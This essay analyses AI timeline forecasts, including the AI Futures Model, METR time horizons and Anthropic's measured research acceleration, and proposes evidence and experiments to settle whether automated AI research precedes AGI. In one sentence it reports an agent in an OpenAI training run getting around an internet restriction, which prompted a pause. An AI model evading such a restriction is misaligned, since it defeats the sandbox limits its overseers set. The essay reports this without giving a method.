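The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. As one of the writers recounts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI in the scenario comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, then improves itself into a superintelligence in about a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion. But his median, the date he thought it was equally likely to come before or after, had already moved to 2028, and some of his co-authors had later medians still. The essay suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

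In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's forecasts with a simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It first estimates when effective compute will be large enough for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. To do this, it extends the trend in time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete) to the horizon the group thinks such a coder would need. It also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward.

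After that, research taste matters most. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still has limited computing power to run them, so it gains more from choosing better ones. In the model, taste improves as effective compute grows, until AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, and long if a shortage of computing power cancels most of the benefit of faster coding.

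Automated research then leads to "top-expert-dominating AI", which meets the top-expert standard for AGI, and finally to ASI. The gap between an ASI and the best human has to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, an ASI has to be 12 above it.

The model therefore puts automated research before AGI by the top-expert standard, mostly because of the definition. The length of the gap is a forecast, but the authors describe the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough. The model supports the first-step view under the top-expert definition of AGI. It has no milestone for the median person, so it leaves the order open under the median-person definition.

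In December 2025, Lifland's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would take less than one year and a 40% chance that it would take more than three. His median date for the automated coder was mid-2032, which is consistent with the date of about 2034 for superintelligence in tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian news report on the new forecasts.

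The simulation can reach ASI in a few years without a self-sustaining acceleration. With Lifland's median settings, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before, because taste improves more slowly than good ideas get harder to find. Growth in computing power and further gains in coding help keep progress going. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and the quickest routes to ASI usually depend on this.

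The new model also put full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* had. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old forecast had not properly accounted for diminishing returns, and a programming error had exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. The first-step view depends on this early help, so the correction weakened the case for that view, at least until new data arrived in 2026.

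### What a time horizon measures

METR publishes the time horizons that the model uses. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software jobs that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. METR tests an AI model on these tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI model's 50% time horizon.

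A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

However, 50% horizons have grown very fast. Import AI puts the leading model's at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

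METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models reliably. In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above that length. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive to build, and skilled people have to complete them first for comparison. Kokotajlo expected this problem in December 2025, and feared that by 2027 nobody could tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or accelerating towards infinity.

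Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, so even perfect measurements wouldn't give a date for it. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. It is also unclear whether each doubling gets easier. Growing from 12 hours to about 12,000, roughly six years of full-time work, would take ten doublings. At the recent rate of four months per doubling, that would take 40 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 26 months, and if each took 10% more, it would take 64.

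The AI Futures Project prefers to assume that doublings get easier. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. This is a reasonable argument about the distant future, but it doesn't show how quickly the doublings get easier now.

### A model without time horizons

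Thomas Kwa of METR criticized this dependence in February 2026. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he notes that the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that setting. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. Its main equation is

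dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f reaches 0.9, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour as it would if AI could do none. The exponent α determines how much extra labour speeds up research, ζ does the same for computing power, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

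Kwa's median date for AI being able to do 99% of research tasks is 2032, and a rough calculation gives nearly the same date. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and raising the share from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about 2 million times as much. Software efficiency starts out growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate held, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Kwa's median is later, presumably because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and improvements get harder to find, which together slightly outweigh AI's increasing help.

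Kwa's model forecasts automated research, but not AGI or ASI. It treats coding and taste as one kind of work, so it can't show which AI will master first. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and puts little weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The AI Futures Project largely accepted the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, and added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). In a simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 in August 2026, its doubling time at five months and the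 uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for the automated coder is May 2028.

This method is less sensitive to its starting point. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly the lowest plausible value for uplift at the time. Starting there would move the date only to spring 2030 if the other two numbers stayed the same. The doubling time is harder to defend, because it relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity.

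The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August it moved again, to November 2027. Brendan Halstead's August median was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's range was wide, with a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

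### The November 2026 forecasts

Until late 2026, progress had been slower than in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year gap between automated coding and superintelligence would become about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, was only 17% of what they had predicted.

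On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

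This is much more than the public data had suggested. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. METR also included models that Anthropic was using internally.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November. With this speedup, AI's effect on research was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

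If the estimate is right, it greatly strengthens the first-step view. If AGI were five years away, a lasting 1.7x speedup would save three and a half years, compared with 11 months for the 1.18x speedup implied by Redwood's earlier estimate.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI, the broadest kind of AGI, before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In many of the futures they consider likely, it would therefore arrive within a few months of automated research.

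They reached these dates in several ways. In one, they kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because typical simulations had grown faster than that. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

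The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend recent trends at a single company. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index measures work that is easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.23. That would be little reason to change a forecast, since Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi.

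Research taste is another reason to doubt the November forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Faster progress on checkable tasks is weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose research directions as well as the best human researcher, so the forecasts could be right about the acceleration and still too early for full automation.

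### What other forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI gets good at programming, then takes on research tasks under human direction, and eventually completes whole research projects by itself. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. The sequence is close to the AI Futures Project's order, but the interviews provide no shared dates and no position for AGI in the sequence.

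The researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to need conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, but they have a financial interest in rapid progress, and people who already expect it may be more likely to join these companies. One interviewee, a start-up founder, came closer to the bridge view. He suggested that AI's uneven abilities might hold back self-improvement, because a model would get stuck in the areas where it was weak. Only 25 of the 182 people the team invited took part, so the numbers don't represent AI researchers in general.

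In Import AI, Jack Clark gives about a 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. His forecast is for automated research, not AGI. Clark thinks AI can already do most of the engineering but hasn't yet shown the creativity that some research needs. If models still can't train their successors on their own by the end of 2028, he expects people will have to invent something new first.

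OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weaker evidence than an independent forecast, because the company needs to attract investors and staff. But by its own measurements, OpenAI met its earlier target, the "research intern", on time.

Other forecasts are about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050 for AGI under the institute's demanding definition. The median among its superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

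The wording of a question can matter even more than that. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for full automation of all human occupations. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the wording must account for much of the 69-year difference.

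| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated research | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AGI, by the top-expert standard | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | ASI | About 1.5 to 2 years after automated coding |
| METR, February 2026 | Automated research (99%) | 2032 |
| Jack Clark | Automated research | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
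| OpenAI | Automated research | March 2028 (target) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AGI, by two definitions | August 2028 and October 2032 |

Only forecasters who date both milestones show how far apart they expect them to be, and of the forecasters compared here, only the AI Futures Project does so. The other dates come from different people, so comparing them doesn't establish the order or the gap. For example, Clark's 2028 for automated research and the experts' 2050 for AGI don't show that automated research will come two decades earlier, because Clark might expect AGI soon after 2028 and the experts might expect automated research in the 2040s.

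### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Some of these dates assume conditions that may not hold. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Kwa makes a similar assumption.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's September call for a broader slowdown,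 while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

These pauses don't seem to have slowed Anthropic much. It finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR's estimate that its pace had doubled is for October, after Anthropic's own pause and Amodei's call. A delay of a few weeks is also small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty, so if automated research doesn't arrive in 2027, a short pause won't be a good explanation.

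A longer slowdown could change the gaps between milestones as well as their dates. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or substantially slow development before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher, partly because they think companies don't yet know how to make such a system safe. If companies stopped there, automated coding could exist for years before automated research. If they stopped just after automating research and restricted its use, the gap between automated research and AGI could grow from the few months in the November forecasts to years.

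## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The claims that make up the two views can all be true at once, so the predictions below use the literal reading of the bridge view, in which AI's research becomes decisive only after AGI. They also use the median-person definition of AGI.

### What each view predicts

| Observation | First-step view | Bridge view |
|---|---|---|
| AI can run AI research unaided but fails at much other office work | Possible, though not required | Should not happen |
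| Pace of progress before AGI, after removing growth in computing power and spending | Clearly faster than before AI helped | Close to the old pace |
| Effect of AI's research on unrelated fields before AGI | AI improves there too | Gains stay mostly in coding, mathematics and other checkable work |
| When the pace changes most | Before general ability, as AI takes over more of the research | Only after general ability |

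If AI learned ordinary office work before it could run a laboratory, the bridge view would be right about the order. The first-step view could still be right, because AI's partial help in building AI might have brought AGI much closer.

A fair test has to measure what AI can do rather than whether companies still employ human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Testers also have to choose the office tasks in advance and give the AI suitable software, so that it doesn't fail only because it has trouble with a mouse and keyboard.

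The pace before AGI is harder to measure because AI companies keep buying more computing power. One way to exclude that growth is to measure how much training a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.55 per year. If AI doubled the speed of this progress, the yearly factor would rise to about 6.5.

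Any comparison should also account for growth in research spending, since a company that hires more people and runs more experiments should find better algorithms sooner even without help from AI. AI products also earn revenue and attract investment, which pay for more computing power. If that money brought AGI closer, AI would have helped to cause AGI as a product rather than as a researcher. But correcting for spending shouldn't remove the work of research agents along with the computing power they run on, because the first-step view is about that work.

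Participants at a July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about whether the gains would spread to unrelated fields. Some thought it obvious that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected companies to need costly new data for each field. The answer depends largely on how well AI learns from limited data and how much a field requires trial and error in which each result determines the next trial.

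Research ability could even accelerate while general ability slows down. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad ability accelerates only if

(strength of the research loop) + (change in pass-through) > 1

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad ability improves when algorithms improve by 1%. The second term is the percentage by which that same improvement changes the pass-through. Suppose the strength of the loop is 1.2, which is enough for research to accelerate. If each 1% improvement in algorithms also reduces the pass-through by 0.3%, the sum is 0.9. The growth rate of broad ability then falls even as algorithms improve at a rising rate. If that happened before AGI, it would be evidence against the first-step view's third claim, even though AI was doing excellent research.

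The timing of the change in pace is hard to judge because general ability won't arrive on a single day. Forecasters could instead agree on a window, such as the period from when AI matches the median worker on half of a fixed set of office tasks to when it does so on nine-tenths. A sharp change before the window would support the first-step view, one after it would support the bridge view, and one inside it would favour neither. Forecasters would also have to agree on what counts as sharp, and Chan, Winter and colleagues admit that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely. They could require the pace to at least double and stay that high for two generations of models, which would exclude some temporary spurts.

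### What would count against both views

If a company automated all of its research well before AGI and progress didn't speed up, that would contradict both the bridge view's claims about order and acceleration and the first-step view's claim about speed. CSET's report describes a similar "fizzle" model, in which AI does more and more of the research but capabilities level off early because the improvements don't lead to enough further improvement.

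Both views would also be wrong if human research and more computing power roughly explained the pace of progress to AGI, and ASI then came decades later, mainly because industry had built more chips. This could happen even if AI did plenty of useful research throughout. A long halt before AGI would also count against both views, though less clearly, since supporters of either could say the process was only delayed.

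CSET also describes an "expanding pie" model, in which people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Progress might be very fast, but people would remain central to it. This would be compatible with the first-step view but not with the bridge view, which requires full automation eventually.

### How far one observation should change the odds

An observation is useful evidence only if it is much more likely under one view than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

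new odds = old odds × (probability under the first-step view / probability under the bridge view)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose auditors find that, after adjusting for growth in computing power and spending, AI progress was at least 1.5 times as fast in the two years before AGI as it had been earlier. Suppose also that this finding has a 60% probability under the first-step view and a 15% probability under the bridge view. Because the finding is four times as likely under the first-step view, someone who started with even odds should now favour that view by 4 to 1, or 80%, and someone who started at 20% should move to 50%.

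Failing to find the speed-up would also be evidence, in this case against the first-step view. That result has a probability of 0.4 if the first-step view is right and 0.85 if the other view is, so even odds would fall to about 0.47 to 1, or a 32% chance that the first-step view is right.

The 80% figure holds only if one of the two views is right. Suppose someone starts with 40% for each view and 20% for neither, and the finding has a probability of 0.3 if neither is right. The first-step view then rises to only 67%, with about 17% each for the bridge view and for neither. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 4, would together raise even odds to 16 to 1. But two analyses of one company's benchmark scores aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

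A rising share of AI-written code is weak evidence for either view. Code is easy to check and companies have plenty of it to train on, so under either view we should expect AI to write nearly all of it before AGI. If the probability of that is 0.95 under the first-step view and 0.90 under the bridge view, seeing it happen would move someone from even odds to only about 51% in favor of the first-step view. A low share would have been more informative, because AI could hardly be a main cause of AGI if it couldn't write most of the code. But AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies, so we can learn little from further increases.

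The share also cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 80% to 100% is an increase of a quarter, whether the value of AI's research stays the same or grows a hundredfold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that measures of automation could miss the most important step. If setting the research direction were the last task left to people, automating it might greatly speed up progress but would barely change the measured share.

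### Indicators from inside AI companies

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators, nine of which could help tell the two views apart. The other five mostly concern how well people can oversee AI's work.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI can write research code, reproduce papers or pick good ideas | Companies and outside testers | First-step view: whether AI short of AGI can do research |
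| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Whoever runs the trials | Bridge view: whether full automation comes after AGI |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Companies; outsiders can make estimates | Both views: when progress speeds up |
| Staff surveys | How much time researchers think AI saves them | Companies | First-step view: whether AI speeds up research |
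| AI's part in major decisions | Who chooses training runs and divides up computing power | Companies, which consider it highly sensitive | Bridge view: when AI takes over the last human tasks |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, planning, reviewing AI's work and so on | Companies | Both views: which tasks people still do |
| Number of researchers | Staff by team and seniority | Companies; outsiders can use sites such as LinkedIn | Bridge view: when companies stop needing researchers |
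| Computing power by use | Shares for experiments, training, research agents and customers | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending | Both views: how much research AI does |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | Both views: whether AI is replacing labour, though only weakly |

Compute efficiency is the most direct of these because it measures progress itself, but it doesn't show whether the progress came from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Larger runs can raise measured efficiency because some algorithms, such as the transformer, are more efficient at scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that found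 no new algorithms could therefore still measure a gain in efficiency by enlarging its training runs.

Compute efficiency also doesn't show how good AI can get. Reaching a score of 50% on a test might take less compute every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. If the test covers the office work that AI still fails at, a best score that doesn't rise would suggest that the research isn't leading to general ability.

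Trials that compare AI alone with teams of people and AI could show when full automation is close. As long as the teams do better, people are still contributing something. Once adding people stops helping, even on long and poorly defined projects, AI may be able to do the work without them. The result would depend on the people's skill and on the rules for working together, so a trial with average programmers would be weak evidence about a laboratory's best researchers.

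Data on how researchers spend their time could show what they contribute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from coding to checking AI's work would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss someone thinking about an experiment on the way home, and researchers may make some of their most important choices away from the screen.

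The number of researchers is easy to misread. A fall could mean a few people now do the work of many. But each person's work may become more valuable as AI takes over other tasks, so companies might keep hiring until just before full automation. CSET's report also warns that headcount could change late, because AI might sideline staff before employers change how they hire and fire.

Capital share is even easier to misinterpret. For example, a company that spends $6 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on people has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86% without any additional automation.

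CSET's report suggests two measures that come closer to measuring research taste. Companies could report how much of their computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI rather than by people. A company's leaders wouldn't give AI's experiments a large share unless they trusted its judgement. Companies could also count the improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. This count would need careful rules, but it would be much harder to raise with routine code.

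The indicators are most useful together. If agents use more computing power and researchers spend less time coding, but efficiency improves at the old rate, AI has replaced labour without speeding up progress. If efficiency also improves faster than before while spending grows steadily, that supports the first-step view.

Most of these indicators show automation only after it has happened, and outsiders have to trust the companies' figures. Companies may want to publicize strong results to attract investors, or to understate automation because they fear government intervention. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports, which companies could share with officials and auditors. They also propose that governments consider having independent evaluators work inside some companies.

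### Experiments that could separate cause from coincidence

Indicators can't show how fast progress would have been without AI. An AI company could find out more directly by withholding AI tools from randomly chosen research teams for several months. It would have to choose whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share code and could pass on AI's help. To keep the comparison fair, the company could let the teams without AI run extra experiments with the computing power their agents would have used.

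The company would also have to judge teams by their results rather than by how much work they produced. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used AI could test each team's best improvement on a larger model. The experiment might still underestimate AI's contribution, because teams without AI would use software that AI had written earlier. It might also overestimate it if researchers were out of practice at working without AI.

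With such an experiment, a large company could probably detect a dramatic gain from AI but might be unable to measure a modest one. As a rough calculation, suppose the results of similar teams typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale). To have an 80% chance of detecting a 75% gain at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 13 teams with AI and 13 without. To have the same chance of detecting a 20% gain, it would need about 120 of each.

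Companies might refuse to give up their best tools for so long, but they could randomly choose which teams get a new model first, since they already use new models internally before releasing them. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomized trial of this kind, which would measure the benefit of additional capability. Suppose the new model scores 4 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the teams that have it get 30% more done. That is a gain of about 6.8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require roughly 15% per point. The two numbers would be comparable only if the trial measured total research effort, not just the time people saved.

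Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that varies labour and computing power separately, and the size of the variation matters a great deal. The table applies the earlier formula for research effort, with computing power held fixed. A lower ρ makes labour a poorer substitute for computing power.

| Increase in labour | Research effort if ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.40 times | 1.33 times |
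| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | 2 times |

If a company only doubled its teams' labour, it couldn't realistically tell these cases apart, even though one has no ceiling and another has a ceiling of 2. A hundredfold increase would make the differences obvious. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on a few small projects. The result would apply only to agents as capable as those tested, and better agents might need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion.

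In their essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many new algorithms they find. The results could reverse the forecast, because all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fall below 1 under one simple assumption, that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers have mostly tried to answer this with statistics on published models, which differ in many ways at once. An experimenter could instead train the same model with old and new algorithms, each on old and new data, and compare the four results. If most of the gain came from the data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven intelligence explosion less likely. Automated researchers might produce some of that data, so the experimenter should also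 record where the data came from.

Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most still worked, automated researchers could do much of their work with small experiments. But a test at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading AI model, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the whole question, partly because the models used to interpret the results could be wrong.

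All of these experiments are about speed. One reader of the essay argued that researchers should instead study what prevents AI from doing the real tasks of AI research, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. The same weaknesses could prevent AI from doing other office work, so studying them would also help show whether gains spread to other work. CSET's report suggests measuring whether AI learns from fewer examples as companies automate more of their research. For a clean test, an outside group could keep a set of tasks from several kinds of office work secret and measure how many examples each new model needed to learn them. If that number fell quickly, and larger models weren't the reason, AI's research would be contributing to general ability.

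### Why new data may not settle the dispute

CSET held a workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. CSET concluded that new data "may be insufficient to resolve conflicting perspectives", because each group could use its assumptions to explain away contrary evidence.

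When AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, someone who predicted slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who predicted fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software for the task and would catch up quickly once they had it. When AI automates more research tasks, someone who predicts fast progress expects each automated task to help automate the next. Someone who predicts slow progress can reply that AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

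The two groups don't correspond exactly to the first-step and bridge views, but supporters of those views can explain away contrary evidence in the same ways. If progress speeds up before AGI, a bridge supporter can call it a temporary spurt in checkable work. If it doesn't, a first-step supporter can say the benefits will show up in the next generation of models.

CSET's report proposes tracking how quickly AI advances through four levels of research work: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. The organizers of the workshop behind the report knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and they warned that little evidence of progress on either might appear until shortly before full automation. Someone who thinks general intelligence must come first could therefore accept every result on engineering and experiments and still expect AI to get stuck on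 ideas until it is generally intelligent.

Randomly withholding AI tools from some research teams avoids much of this problem, because those teams show how research goes without AI, so neither side has to assume the answer. If a well-run trial found that AI more than doubled the teams' results, a bridge supporter could no longer attribute the gain to more computing power or easier problems. They could still argue that the gain wouldn't last or wouldn't lead to AGI, so the company would have to repeat the trial with new models and test those models' progress in other fields.

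Bridge supporters would also struggle to explain away an AI that ran a research programme without people but failed office tasks that both sides had chosen beforehand. Without that agreement, they could decide afterwards that the tasks weren't part of general intelligence. The test can refute the bridge view's claim about order but can't confirm it, because if no such AI has appeared by a given date, one might still appear the next year.

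The experiment with a hundred times as much labour would give a firm answer up to the size the company tested. Beyond that, both sides would have to extrapolate using their old assumptions. The bridge view's central prediction is that progress accelerates once a general system takes over the research, and nobody can test that directly before AGI exists. If progress accelerated as fast as some forecasters expect, the evidence might arrive only months before ASI.
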